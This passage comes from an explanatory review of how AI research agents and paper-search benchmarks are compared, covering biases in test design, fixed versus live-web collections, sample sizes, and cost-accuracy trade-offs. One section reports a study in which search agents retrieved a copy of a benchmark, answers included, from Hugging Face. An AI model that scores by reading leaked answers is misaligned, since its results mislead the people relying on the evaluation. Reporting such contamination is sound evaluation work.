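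Qian and colleagues used both measures to compare DeepXiv with five platforms: Google Scholar, Google's AI-based Scholar Labs, the preprint site alphaXiv, the paper-search agent PaSa, and Asta. They wrote 50 queries, each combining several conditions that identify a single paper. For example, one query was for a paper on an "imagination-driven agent" that balances rescuing others against environmental harm in grid-world tasks.

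They report that DeepXiv had higher Recall@1 and Recall@10 than the other platforms and was substantially faster than those that run an agent. They give the values only in a chart, as they did for their 47-question test. They attribute the speed to staged reading, in which DeepXiv first screens candidates by their headers, whereas PaSa and alphaXiv often check a candidate by reading its full text.

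The difference in collections favours DeepXiv, which searches only preprints from one archive, because the published answers all come from that archive. Google Scholar also covers journal articles, books and theses, so many more wrong papers could push the right one down the list. It may also return the journal version of the target, and Qian and colleagues don't explain whether that counts as a hit. If a fifth of the targets had been journal articles with no preprint, DeepXiv's recall could not have exceeded 80%.

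The choice of targets may also be narrow. Qian and colleagues print three of the 50 queries with their answers. Two of the answers have consecutive archive numbers from the very start of January 2024, and the third is among the first few hundred submissions of January 2025. This suggests that the targets may not be a random sample of the archive, though three examples can't establish how the team chose the other 47.

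The wording of the queries could also help DeepXiv. They read like condensed abstracts, so they should match DeepXiv's index of titles, abstracts and section summaries well. Google Scholar users usually type a few keywords, but each of the three published queries is a question of more than 25 words. Such questions are a poor test of what a practised user could find with Google Scholar.

Qian and colleagues tested their own system, so they knew its strengths when they designed the test. The result may still be correct, and outsiders with the full list of queries could easily check it because each query has a single correct answer. The result is reasonable evidence that DeepXiv can find a preprint from a detailed description, but weak evidence that it would suit a researcher who needs every paper on a topic or who works in a field that publishes mainly in journals.

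### AstaBench's shared collection

Bragg and colleagues built AstaBench partly to remove such differences. It supplies standard tools for searching a large collection of papers by relevance or title, retrieving passages, and listing the papers that cite a given paper. Agents can find only papers published before a cutoff date, which is 1 May 2025 for ScholarQA-CS2 (the long-answer test), 1 June 2025 for the paper-finding test, and 17 October 2024 for LitQA2. An agent tested in 2027 should therefore search nearly the same literature as one tested in 2025.

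Many products can't use these tools because their search is built in. Bragg and colleagues include these products anyway and label every entry in two ways.

| Label | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Standard | Uses only the supplied tools |
| Tools | Custom interface | Uses its own tools on the same collection, with the same cutoff |
| Tools | Fully custom | Uses tools or sources outside these limits |
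| Openness | Open code, open model | Outsiders can rerun everything |
| Openness | Open code, closed model | Outsiders can rerun it while the provider offers the model |
| Openness | Closed, with a programming interface | Outsiders can check results but not rebuild the system |
| Openness | Closed, website only | Outsiders have to collect answers through the website |

Differences in agents' scores are easier to explain when the agents share the same tools. Bragg and colleagues ran a simple ReAct agent, which alternates reasoning and tool calls, with nine models and the standard tools. Its ScholarQA-CS2 score ranged from 24.8 with Llama 4 Scout to 79.8 with GPT-5. The papers and the agent were the same, so the difference comes from the models.

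They also ran GPT-5 in several agents that searched the same collection. Smolagents Coder, which writes its tool calls as program code, scored 68.4. ReAct scored 79.8, and Asta Scholar QA, which follows a fixed sequence of steps designed for cited reports, scored 85.9. The agent's design therefore changed the score by more than 17 points with the same model and papers.

### The 2025 scores of commercial products

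The table shows the commercial research products' scores on the 100 questions of ScholarQA-CS2. Scores are out of 100, with 95% margins of error.

| Product | Score | Source of the answers | Cost figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit | 85.5 ± 1.6 | Submitted by Elicit, April 2025 | No |
| SciSpace Deep Review | 84.6 ± 1.3 | Submitted by SciSpace, June 2025 | No |
| FutureHouse Crow | 81.1 ± 1.7 | Programming interface | Yes |
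| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.4 ± 1.4 | Programming interface | Yes |
| FutureHouse Falcon | 77.6 ± 1.3 | Programming interface | Yes |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 67.3 ± 1.2 | Programming interface, August 2025 | Yes |

Elicit and SciSpace have no cost figure, so a chart of score against cost cannot include them. Bragg and colleagues classify both as closed products available only through a website.

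All six products are labeled "fully custom". They searched their own sources without AstaBench's date cutoff, so Perplexity, tested in August, could have found papers that didn't exist when Elicit submitted its answers in April. The table therefore has some of the same weaknesses as DeepXiv's comparison, although the labels make them visible.

The scoring rules affect the order as well. ScholarQA-CS2 gives full citation credit only if the system supplies a supporting quotation from the source. If the judge accepts a citation on the basis of the paper's title alone, it earns half. Perplexity's programming interface didn't return quotations, so Bragg and colleagues graded the product as if it cited only titles and web addresses. Its citation recall and citation precision could therefore reach at most 0.5 each. Even with perfect coverage and relevance, its total could not exceed

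(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75.

Perplexity's 67.3 is therefore out of 75. The lack of quotations makes its claims harder for readers to check, but it also makes the gap between Perplexity and the other products a poor measure of how well Perplexity finds and explains research. Bragg and colleagues also attribute the high scores of Elicit, SciSpace and Asta Scholar QA to their citation scores.

A quotation can earn full credit even if it doesn't appear in the source, because the scoring doesn't check. Bragg and colleagues discarded quotations from systems that had no access to real papers, but a system with access can also misquote. Text matching like Imran and Solanky's would catch misquotations.

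The OpenAI, Perplexity and FutureHouse products returned plain text, so Gemini 2.5 Flash had to split their reports into sections and identify the citations before the judge could grade them. This step added another source of error, because any citation that Gemini missed would have lowered the product's score.

The simple ReAct agent with GPT-5 scored 79.8, about the same as OpenAI Deep Research. Access to a good collection of papers was apparently enough for a basic agent to match a commercial product on this test.

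These scores are for 2025 products. In November 2026, *DRBench Pro* (2026) reported overall coverage scores on 24 professional research cases of 52.2 for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, 47.1 for Perplexity's agent and 38.4 for Qwen's. LangChain's open-source agent, Open Deep Research, scored higher than o3 Deep Research when running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. It also scored 11.7 points higher than the benchmark's own research framework using the same model. The paper did not test the systems with matched research budgets, so the extra points may come from more searching rather than a better design.

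### A benchmark from the makers of Asta

Ai2 builds both AstaBench and Asta. Its product page, *Asta*, presents the two together and describes the benchmark as a way to build trust in the agents. An Ai2 system, Asta Scholar QA with added tables, ranked first on ScholarQA-CS2, scoring 88.7 ± 1.2 with o3.

To make the comparison fair, Bragg and colleagues worked with rival developers where possible, including Elicit, FutureHouse and SciSpace, and published the benchmark code and experiment logs. Elicit and SciSpace chose to submit their own answers, which protects them from being tested with poor settings. But this arrangement also lets a company choose which version to test and when, or stay out of the comparison.

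PaperFindingBench shows how a developer's own system can influence a benchmark for or against that system. Bragg and colleagues deliberately picked many queries on which Ai2's search agent, Paper Finder, had failed or found little, which works against Paper Finder. But they also used Paper Finder to estimate how many relevant papers exist for a broad query, a number that is unknown but is needed to calculate Recall@k. They ran several versions of the agent with a lenient threshold, combined the results and multiplied the total by a factor between 2 and 10. They then set k to the estimate.

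Suppose the versions of Paper Finder return 30 different papers and the factor is 4. The estimate is 120, and a system with 24 relevant papers among its first 120 results gets a recall of 24/120 = 0.20. If only 60 relevant papers really exist, its true recall is 0.40. All systems share the same estimate, so an error affects the level of the scores more than the ranking. The best score on the whole test, Paper Finder's 39.7, therefore doesn't mean that it missed 60% of the relevant papers. (For broad queries, the score also depends on how high the relevant papers are in the list.)

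A change to the paper-search instructions had a clearer effect on the comparison. In October 2025, Bragg and colleagues reworded them to reflect the scoring criteria more fairly. The current version asks agents to find as many highly relevant papers as possible and allows up to 250. After the change, general agents did better on PaperFindingBench, but results on the LitQA2 search test were mixed, and the cost of both tests roughly doubled.

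Paper Finder's score didn't change, because it replaces that part of the instructions with its own. Before the update, it scored more than twice as high as the best ReAct agent on PaperFindingBench. Afterwards, it scored about 1.5 times as high (39.7 compared with 26.4). On the LitQA2 search test, Bragg and colleagues had reported a 15% lead for Paper Finder, which fell to about 10% in the updated results (a Recall@30 of 90.7% compared with 82.7%). Part of the original lead therefore came from unclear instructions to the other agents, though Paper Finder still won the paper-finding test by a wide margin.

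The Paper Finder in AstaBench is a frozen, simplified version of the one on Asta's website. It answers in a single turn without asking for clarification. Qian and colleagues compared DeepXiv with the public Asta platform, so the two studies tested different systems under the name Asta.

Outside teams can submit to the leaderboard and have beaten Ai2's agents on at least one test. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an official score of 81.6%, compared with 68.2% for the best original entry. That test has 40 tasks in which an agent designs and runs experiments, so the score doesn't measure how well an agent answers questions from papers. Some developers use the literature tests in their own studies. For example, *DEEPRUBRIC* applied AstaBench's official scoring code to the 100 questions of ScholarQA-CS2.

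### The live web and fixed collections

Testing products on the live web comes closest to what users experience. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests seven deep-research agents this way, including those from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, each through its own product interface. *LiveResearchBench* (2025) consists of 100 tasks on everyday, business and academic subjects that require current information from the web. The tasks took over 1,500 hours to prepare.

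However, nobody can repeat such a test exactly. The answer to a question about the last month's best benchmark score changes from month to month, and web pages change or disappear. If an evaluator tests one product in April and another in August, the second may do better only because someone published a useful review in between.

A platform can answer the same question differently each time. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, gave Asta the same ten queries in two rounds and found notable changes in the references it cited. These changes could come from new papers in the database, a product update or randomness in the model. An evaluator can measure the randomness by repeating each query several times on one day. If the answers differ more between months than within a day, the database or the product has probably changed.

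The live web may also contain the answers to the test. In SciConBench, the main risk is that an agent finds the review that supplied the reference answer, so the clean-room filter blocks that review. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) found that agents can also retrieve the benchmark itself. On three widely used question sets, agents retrieved a copy of the dataset, including its answers, from Hugging Face for about 3% of the questions. Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%.

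If that means 15 percentage points, the leak raised the overall score by less than half a point. This is too little to explain a large lead, but the estimate covers only one website. Leaks also tend to grow as a benchmark ages and people discuss its questions online. DeepXiv's test now has a small leak, because an agent that finds Qian and colleagues' paper can read the answers to the three printed queries.

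A fixed collection prevents most of these problems and lets an evaluator change one part at a time. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) pairs difficult web-search questions from BrowseComp with a fixed set of about 100,000 documents. People checked that the set contains the evidence needed for each question. GPT-5 answered 55.9% correctly with keyword search and 70.1% with a strong embedding search. Both runs used the same model and documents, so the 14-point gain came from the search method. On the live web, the result would also have reflected differences between the two search engines' indexes.

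The choice of collection can still favour some systems. According to Ai2, LitQA2 originally had no fixed corpus, so Ai2 adapted the benchmark to its own index. The main test therefore covers only the 85 questions whose source papers are in that index in full. The table shows how this affected Recall@30.

| System | Questions | Full text available | Recall@30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | All 199 | All source papers | 62.8% |
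| Paper Finder | All 199 | Fewer than half | 64.3% |
| Paper Finder | 75 test questions | All source papers | 90.7% |

Paper Finder's recall was 26 points higher on the 75 test questions than on the full set. It found about 46% of the target papers for which it had only the abstract, as calculated from these figures and its result on the ten remaining full-text questions. A researcher who can't choose questions to suit the index should expect recall closer to that on the full set. Selecting the questions this way also removes any advantage a rival might have from covering the missing papers.

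Developers can adapt their systems to a fixed collection over time, as Ai2 has with an index that its own products use. A date cutoff also can't remove what a model learned in training. The training data of a model trained in 2026 may include papers, and even test answers, that were unavailable to 2025 models, so it can score higher without searching better.

Evaluators can combine the two approaches, as SciConBench does with its fixed core set and monthly additions. For tests on the live web, they can run all the products within the same few days, save the answers with the cited pages, and search those pages for copies of the questions. They can also test on a stored copy of the web. Using DeepResearchGym's copy did not change the ranking of research systems, so for many questions the live web may add little except realism.

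### How many questions a comparison needs

Even a perfectly controlled test can give the wrong ranking if it has too few questions. If a platform gets a share p of n questions right, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 50 questions and 80% correct, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.111, or about 11 percentage points. The result is compatible with a true success rate from 69% to 91%.

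| Questions | Margin at 80% correct |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 points |
| 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 200 | ±5.5 points |
| 500 | ±3.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. A platform that finds all 50 targets would get a margin of zero, although its true failure rate could still be about 6%.

These margins apply to one platform at a time. When two platforms answer the same questions, a paired test is usually more informative, because it uses only the questions on which their results differ. Suppose platform A finds 40 of 50 targets and platform B finds 33. The table shows two ways this could happen.

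| | Similar platforms | Different platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Both find the target | 32 | 25 |
| Only A finds it | 8 | 15 |
| Only B finds it | 1 | 8 |
| Neither finds it | 9 | 2 |
| Chance of a split this uneven if they are equally good | 4% | 21% |

The last row uses the exact form of McNemar's test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss. A leads by seven targets in both columns, but the evidence is much stronger in the first, where A won eight of nine disagreements. Recall figures alone don't distinguish the two cases, so evaluators should publish the result of every query. Comparing a platform with five rivals also increases the chance of a false win. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false win is up to 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

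For scores on a scale, the paired method uses the difference on each question. If two systems have margins m₁ and m₂, and their scores across questions have a correlation of r, the margin of the difference is

√(m₁² + m₂² − 2 r m₁ m₂).

Elicit leads SciSpace by 0.9 points on ScholarQA-CS2, but they are effectively tied because the margin of error on the difference is 2.1 points if their scores are uncorrelated and 1.5 if the correlation is 0.5. Elicit's 4.4-point lead over FutureHouse Crow exceeds the margin of 2.3 at zero correlation, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. A larger sample would not change the effect of the scoring rules, and Perplexity would lose half its citation credit however many questions the test had.

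Running each query several times reduces the error caused by variation between runs. Suppose a platform always finds the target for 30 of 50 queries and finds it half the time for the other 20, so its average is 80%. One run per query gives the usual margin of 11.1 points, and five runs per query reduce it to 7.8. An evaluator who treated the 250 runs as 250 separate queries would calculate 5.0, which is too small. Even with unlimited runs, the margin would be 6.8 points, because the 50 queries are a sample of what people might ask. If the budget allows 250 runs, running 250 different queries once each gives a better estimate of the average.

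Repetition is still necessary for measuring consistency. The platform in this example would find the target in all five runs for only about 61% of the queries. For AA-AnalystAgent, a test of analyst tasks, Artificial Analysis reports both the average success rate in a single run and the share of tasks solved in all five runs. GPT-5.5 had the highest single-run average, 66%, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5 solved the largest share of tasks in all five runs. In principle, the two measures can differ greatly. A model with a 66% chance of solving each task would solve only 13% of them in all five runs, while a model that always solved the same 64% of tasks would score 64% on both measures.

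## Reading quality, cost and time together

Suppose four research agents answer the same 500 questions, with these made-up results.

| System | Correct | Cost per question | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $0.05 | 120 s |
| B | 72% | $0.40 | 300 s |
| C | 70% | $0.90 | 60 s |
| D | 80% | $2.00 | 600 s |

B is more accurate and cheaper than C, so there is no reason to choose C if time doesn't matter. No system beats A, B or D on both accuracy and cost, so these three form the Pareto frontier. The frontier doesn't determine which of the three is best. Each extra percentage point of accuracy costs about 3 cents per question when moving from A to B, and 20 cents when moving from B to D.

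If time also matters, C returns to the frontier because it is five times as fast as B. A system now leaves the frontier only if another is at least as good on accuracy, cost and time, and better on at least one of them. Every added measure makes it less likely that such a system exists, so a comparison with many measures may leave nearly every system on the frontier.

Users can also split their questions between systems. Suppose a fifth system gets 73% right at $1.20. Neither B nor D beats it on both measures, but sending half the questions to B and half to D would also cost $1.20 on average and get 76% right. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, therefore leave such a system off the frontier. Splitting helps a company with thousands of questions but not a researcher with only one, who gets either B's answer or D's.

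Without mixing, the cheapest system is always on the frontier, however bad its answers are. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by including the option of running no agent, which costs nothing and gets nothing right. An agent that gets 5% right at $0.04 then drops off the frontier, because running B on a tenth of the questions would cost the same and get 7.2% right.

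### How repeated attempts buy accuracy

In their 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators need to control for cost even if they care only about good agent design, because a developer can raise accuracy just by running the same model more often. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, its attempts are independent, and its wrong answers all agree. A majority vote over five attempts is right 68% of the time, at five times the cost. (If the chance is only 40%, voting lowers it to 32%.)

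Retrying helps even more when software can check an answer. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, went from solving almost no problems to solving over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem and over 30% with a million. A problem counted as solved if any of AlphaCode's ten best attempts was right.

Kapoor and colleagues compared three published agents (Reflexion, LDB and LATS) with simple repetition on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that come with example tests. One repetition method, "warming", called the model up to five times until its code passed the example tests, making the output a little more random each time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the best agent's. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. The agents' planning and self-criticism may therefore have added nothing on these problems, although the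 models date from 2024 and the problems were fairly easy.

A research question has no example tests, so an agent needs another signal to decide when to try again, such as whether its quotations appear in the cited papers. Having a language model pick the best of several drafts is less reliable than running a test, because such judges miss many errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against experiments that retry only because the evaluator knows the first answer was wrong. Users don't have that information, so these experiments understate the work needed to decide when to retry.

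The 2025 leaderboard reported costs on a larger scale, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. The tasks covered coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The most expensive model was on the cost-accuracy frontier in only one benchmark, and on average, fewer than a third of the models were on it per benchmark. In one web navigation test, two combinations of model and agent software cost $171 and $1,577 but differed in accuracy by only two percentage points. Higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

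The frontier can also depend on whether it is drawn using tokens or dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens, but in only one when they counted dollars. Publishing token counts along with dollar costs lets readers redraw the frontier when prices change, as when o3's price was cut by 80% after its release. Kapoor and colleagues didn't report latency, because their many parallel runs could hit rate limits that an ordinary user wouldn't.

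### AstaBench's scores against cost

The table shows some of the 2025 results on ScholarQA-CS2, AstaBench's long-answer test. Scholar QA is Ai2's agent with a fixed sequence of steps, and ReAct is the simple general agent. The last column is based on all the systems with a known cost and does not account for mixing.

| System | Model | Score | Cost per question | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
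| OpenSciLM | OpenScholar's 8B model | 58.0 ± 2.6 | $0.004 | Yes |
| Scholar QA | GPT-4o-mini | 78.5 ± 1.9 | $0.012 | Yes |
| FutureHouse Crow | Several | 81.1 ± 1.7 | $0.107 | Yes |
| Scholar QA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7 ± 1.4 | $0.126 | Yes |
| ReAct | GPT-5 | 79.8 ± 3.5 | $0.373 | No |
| Scholar QA | GPT-5 | 85.9 ± 1.6 | $1.099 | No |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Several | 79.4 ± 1.4 | $1.803 | No |
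| Scholar QA with tables | o3 | 88.7 ± 1.2 | $2.932 | Yes |

Scholar QA cost almost nine times as much with GPT-5 as with Gemini 2.5 Flash and scored 1.8 points lower. That difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 was worse, but there is no sign that the extra 97 cents improved the answers. Scholar QA with tables and o3 had the highest score in the table, but its cost is also hard to justify. It cost 23 times as much as the Gemini version for one extra point, which could be chance.

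Crow is on the frontier only if users can't mix systems. Sending five sixths of the questions to Scholar QA with Gemini and the rest to the GPT-4o-mini version would cost the same as Crow, $0.107, and score about 86.

The general agent with GPT-5 scored about the same as Scholar QA with GPT-4o-mini but cost 31 times as much. On this task, Scholar QA's fixed sequence of steps made up for its much weaker model. Bragg and colleagues noticed that most of their specialised agents did worse with GPT-5 than with earlier models, while ReAct did much better. They suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style work, in which case specialised sequences could become less useful as models improve.

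A system that is good value overall can be poor value on a particular task. Bragg and colleagues describe ReAct with GPT-5-mini as the best economical choice across AstaBench, where it scored 32% overall at four cents per problem. But on ScholarQA-CS2, it scored only 26.7 and cost more than twice as much as Scholar QA with GPT-4o-mini.

The paper-finding test has an extreme case of a cheap model running up a high cost.

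| System | Model | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper Finder | Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o | 39.7 | $0.063 |
| ReAct | GPT-5 | 26.4 | $0.428 |
| ReAct | Llama 4 Scout | 5.4 | $2.816 |
| Smolagents Coder | Llama 4 Scout | 7.0 | $0.013 |

Llama 4 Scout with ReAct was the most expensive system tested, probably because cheap models often take extra steps and loop in that agent. The same model in Smolagents Coder scored about the same for less than 0.5% of the cost, so the high cost came from the combination of model and agent. Neither version was useful for finding papers.

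### DR Tulu 2 against larger models

All of these models are now old, and much smaller ones have since become competitive. DR Tulu 2, which Ai2 released on 1 December 2026, has only 4 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues report that it averaged 49.3% accuracy on ten research benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for the best earlier open research agent. Qwen3.5-397B, a general model nearly 100 times the size of DR Tulu 2, scored less than one percentage point higher.

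Chen and colleagues plot accuracy against API cost per question, on a scale from zero to 25 cents. They report that DR Tulu 2 achieves the best results of any open research agent at a fraction of the cost. If the larger Qwen model costs several times as much, it is hard to justify for a user who would accept an average accuracy 0.9 points lower.

That average covers web search, finance and science, so it may not reflect the trade-off on scientific questions alone. On FrontierScience-Research, one of the ten benchmarks, DR Tulu 2 scored 39.0%. To judge the trade-off, a researcher would need each model's cost and accuracy on scientific questions.

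The API cost also leaves out training. Chen and colleagues put the search fees for training on the live web at $4,548, compared with $17.52 for their local indexes. At a saving of five cents per question, a developer would recover the live-web fees after about 91,000 questions and the local-index cost after about 350. These figures don't include the cost of the chips used for training.

*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* reports that the previous version, DR Tulu-8B, scored 0.7% higher than OpenAI's commercial research agent on average across four benchmarks, at a thousandth of the cost per query. The 0.7% lead could easily disappear in another test, but DR Tulu-8B would still be much cheaper even if the cost estimate were far off.

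### Comparing systems at equal budgets

An agent that uses more tokens may score higher because of its design or only because of the extra tokens. An evaluator can test this by giving the simpler system at least as many tokens and comparing again. Ak, Mohta and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*, using 1,082 questions about 135 long PDFs. The documents are not a scientific corpus, and each question comes with the right document, so the systems only have to find the right pages.

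The fixed pipeline selects the pages that best match the question and sends images of them to the model. The agent starts with a list of the document's sections, figures and tables, and can then search the text or open pages, figures and tables. It typically needed two tool calls. Both systems ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| System | Input tokens | Average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 5 pages | 7,600 | 0.502 |
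| Fixed, 10 pages | 15,000 | 0.514 |
| Fixed, 20 pages | 27,000 | 0.508 |
| Agent | 20,000 | 0.625 |

With its usual five pages, the fixed pipeline used less than half as many tokens as the agent, so the comparison wasn't equal. With 20 pages, it used more tokens than the agent but still scored 11.6 points lower (95% interval 8.7 to 14.6). Extra pages stopped helping after about ten, so the agent's lead came from choosing what to read.

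The agent's lead depended on the model. With Qwen3.5-27B, the agent was only 2.1 points ahead at matched tokens, which could be chance. With Qwen3.5-4B, it scored lower than a five-page pipeline (0.471 compared with 0.551) and used over eight times as many tokens. On about half the questions, the small model submitted its answer again instead of stopping, and each repetition sent the whole context back to the model.

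A token budget has to include the tokens that helper models use. The best fixed pipeline with Sonnet scored 0.533 at a listed 7,600 tokens, but that figure leaves out the roughly 63,000 tokens per question that a second model read to choose the five pages. With both models counted, the pipeline used over three times as many tokens as the agent and scored lower.

Systems that use the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time. The agent took a median of about 11 seconds, compared with 5 to 6 seconds for five-page pipelines, so an eight-second limit would favour the pipelines. Ak and colleagues also tested sending the document's extracted text without images. This scored 0.480 and used 27,000 tokens, both worse than a five-page pipeline. But it took only 3.5 seconds, so it would be on a frontier that included time.

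### Reducing the results to one number

A leaderboard or a purchasing decision often needs a single ranking. The simplest measure is

cost per correct answer = total spending / number of correct answers = c / p,

where c is the average cost per question and p the share of correct answers. The table applies it to four of Bragg and colleagues' results on the 75 multiple-choice questions in AstaBench's version of LitQA2. The last column adds $3 for a researcher to check each answer, which is six minutes at $30 an hour.

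| System | Accuracy | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer | With a $3 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, GPT-5 | 82.7% | $0.276 | $0.334 | $3.96 |
| ReAct, GPT-5-mini | 74.7% | $0.075 | $0.100 | $4.12 |
| Smolagents Coder, GPT-4.1 | 65.3% | $0.035 | $0.054 | $4.65 |
| Smolagents Coder, GPT-5-mini | 50.7% | $0.015 | $0.030 | $5.95 |

The system with the lowest cost per correct answer is wrong half the time. Ranking systems by this measure would make sense if the user could recognise wrong answers for free and ask different questions until enough answers were right. If checking each answer costs $3, the ranking reverses completely, because the cheap systems waste more of the researcher's time.

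The measure also works only when answers are either right or wrong. A score of 58 on ScholarQA-CS2 doesn't mean 58% of the reports are usable, so dividing cost by that score has no clear meaning. An evaluator could instead set a minimum score for a usable report and count how many reports reach it.

Another option is to fix the budget and choose the most accurate system within it. Of the four systems in the table, the most accurate is Smolagents Coder with GPT-4.1 at a limit of 5 cents per question, ReAct with GPT-5-mini at 10 cents, and ReAct with GPT-5 at 30 cents. A user who needs a certain accuracy can instead choose the cheapest system that reaches it.

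*Agentic AutoRAG* (2026), which compares methods for tuning a search-and-read pipeline on healthcare documents, contains a real reversal of this kind. A pipeline tuned by a language-model agent reached 71.5% accuracy at $0.000288 per query, while one tuned by a standard statistical method needed $0.001284. But between $0.000097 and $0.000236 per query, the statistical method was more accurate. Both methods were below 60% accuracy in that range, so requiring at least 60% would have ruled out the reversal.

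A weighted sum puts a price on accuracy. If a correct answer is worth v dollars to the user, then

net value per question = v × p − c.

Of the four LitQA2 systems, Smolagents Coder with GPT-5-mini has the highest net value if a correct answer is worth less than about $0.14. Smolagents Coder with GPT-4.1 is best from there to $0.43, ReAct with GPT-5-mini from $0.43 to $2.51, and ReAct with GPT-5 above $2.51. If a wrong answer does harm, the same thresholds apply to the value of a correct answer plus the harm from a wrong one, both in dollars. For a researcher who gains $1 from a correct answer and loses $4 from a wrong one, that sum is $5, so ReAct with GPT-5 is best.

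These limits are only as reliable as the accuracy figures. ReAct's accuracy was eight points higher with GPT-5 than with GPT-5-mini, but the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points. If the true difference were two points, GPT-5 would be worth its extra cost only when a correct answer was worth more than about $10.

Some weighted sums use relative cost instead of dollars, so adding an irrelevant system can change how the others rank. Suppose a leaderboard gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and cheapness a weight of 0.2, where cheapness is 1 minus a system's cost divided by the highest cost in the table. Of the made-up systems, B scores 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.736 and D scores 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.640. If someone then adds a useless system that costs $20 per question, B's score rises to 0.772 and D's to 0.820, so D overtakes B although neither system has changed.

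Waiting time can also be given a dollar value and included in the calculation. The table uses the same made-up systems, with a correct answer worth $10 and waiting time worth $30 an hour.

| System | Net value, ignoring time | Cost of waiting | Net value, including time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5.95 | $1.00 | $4.95 |
| B | $6.80 | $2.50 | $4.30 |
| C | $6.10 | $0.50 | $5.60 |
| D | $6.00 | $5.00 | $1.00 |

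B is best if waiting time doesn't matter, and C is best if the user has to wait for the answer. A researcher who does other work while the agent runs loses little by waiting, so the first column of values applies.
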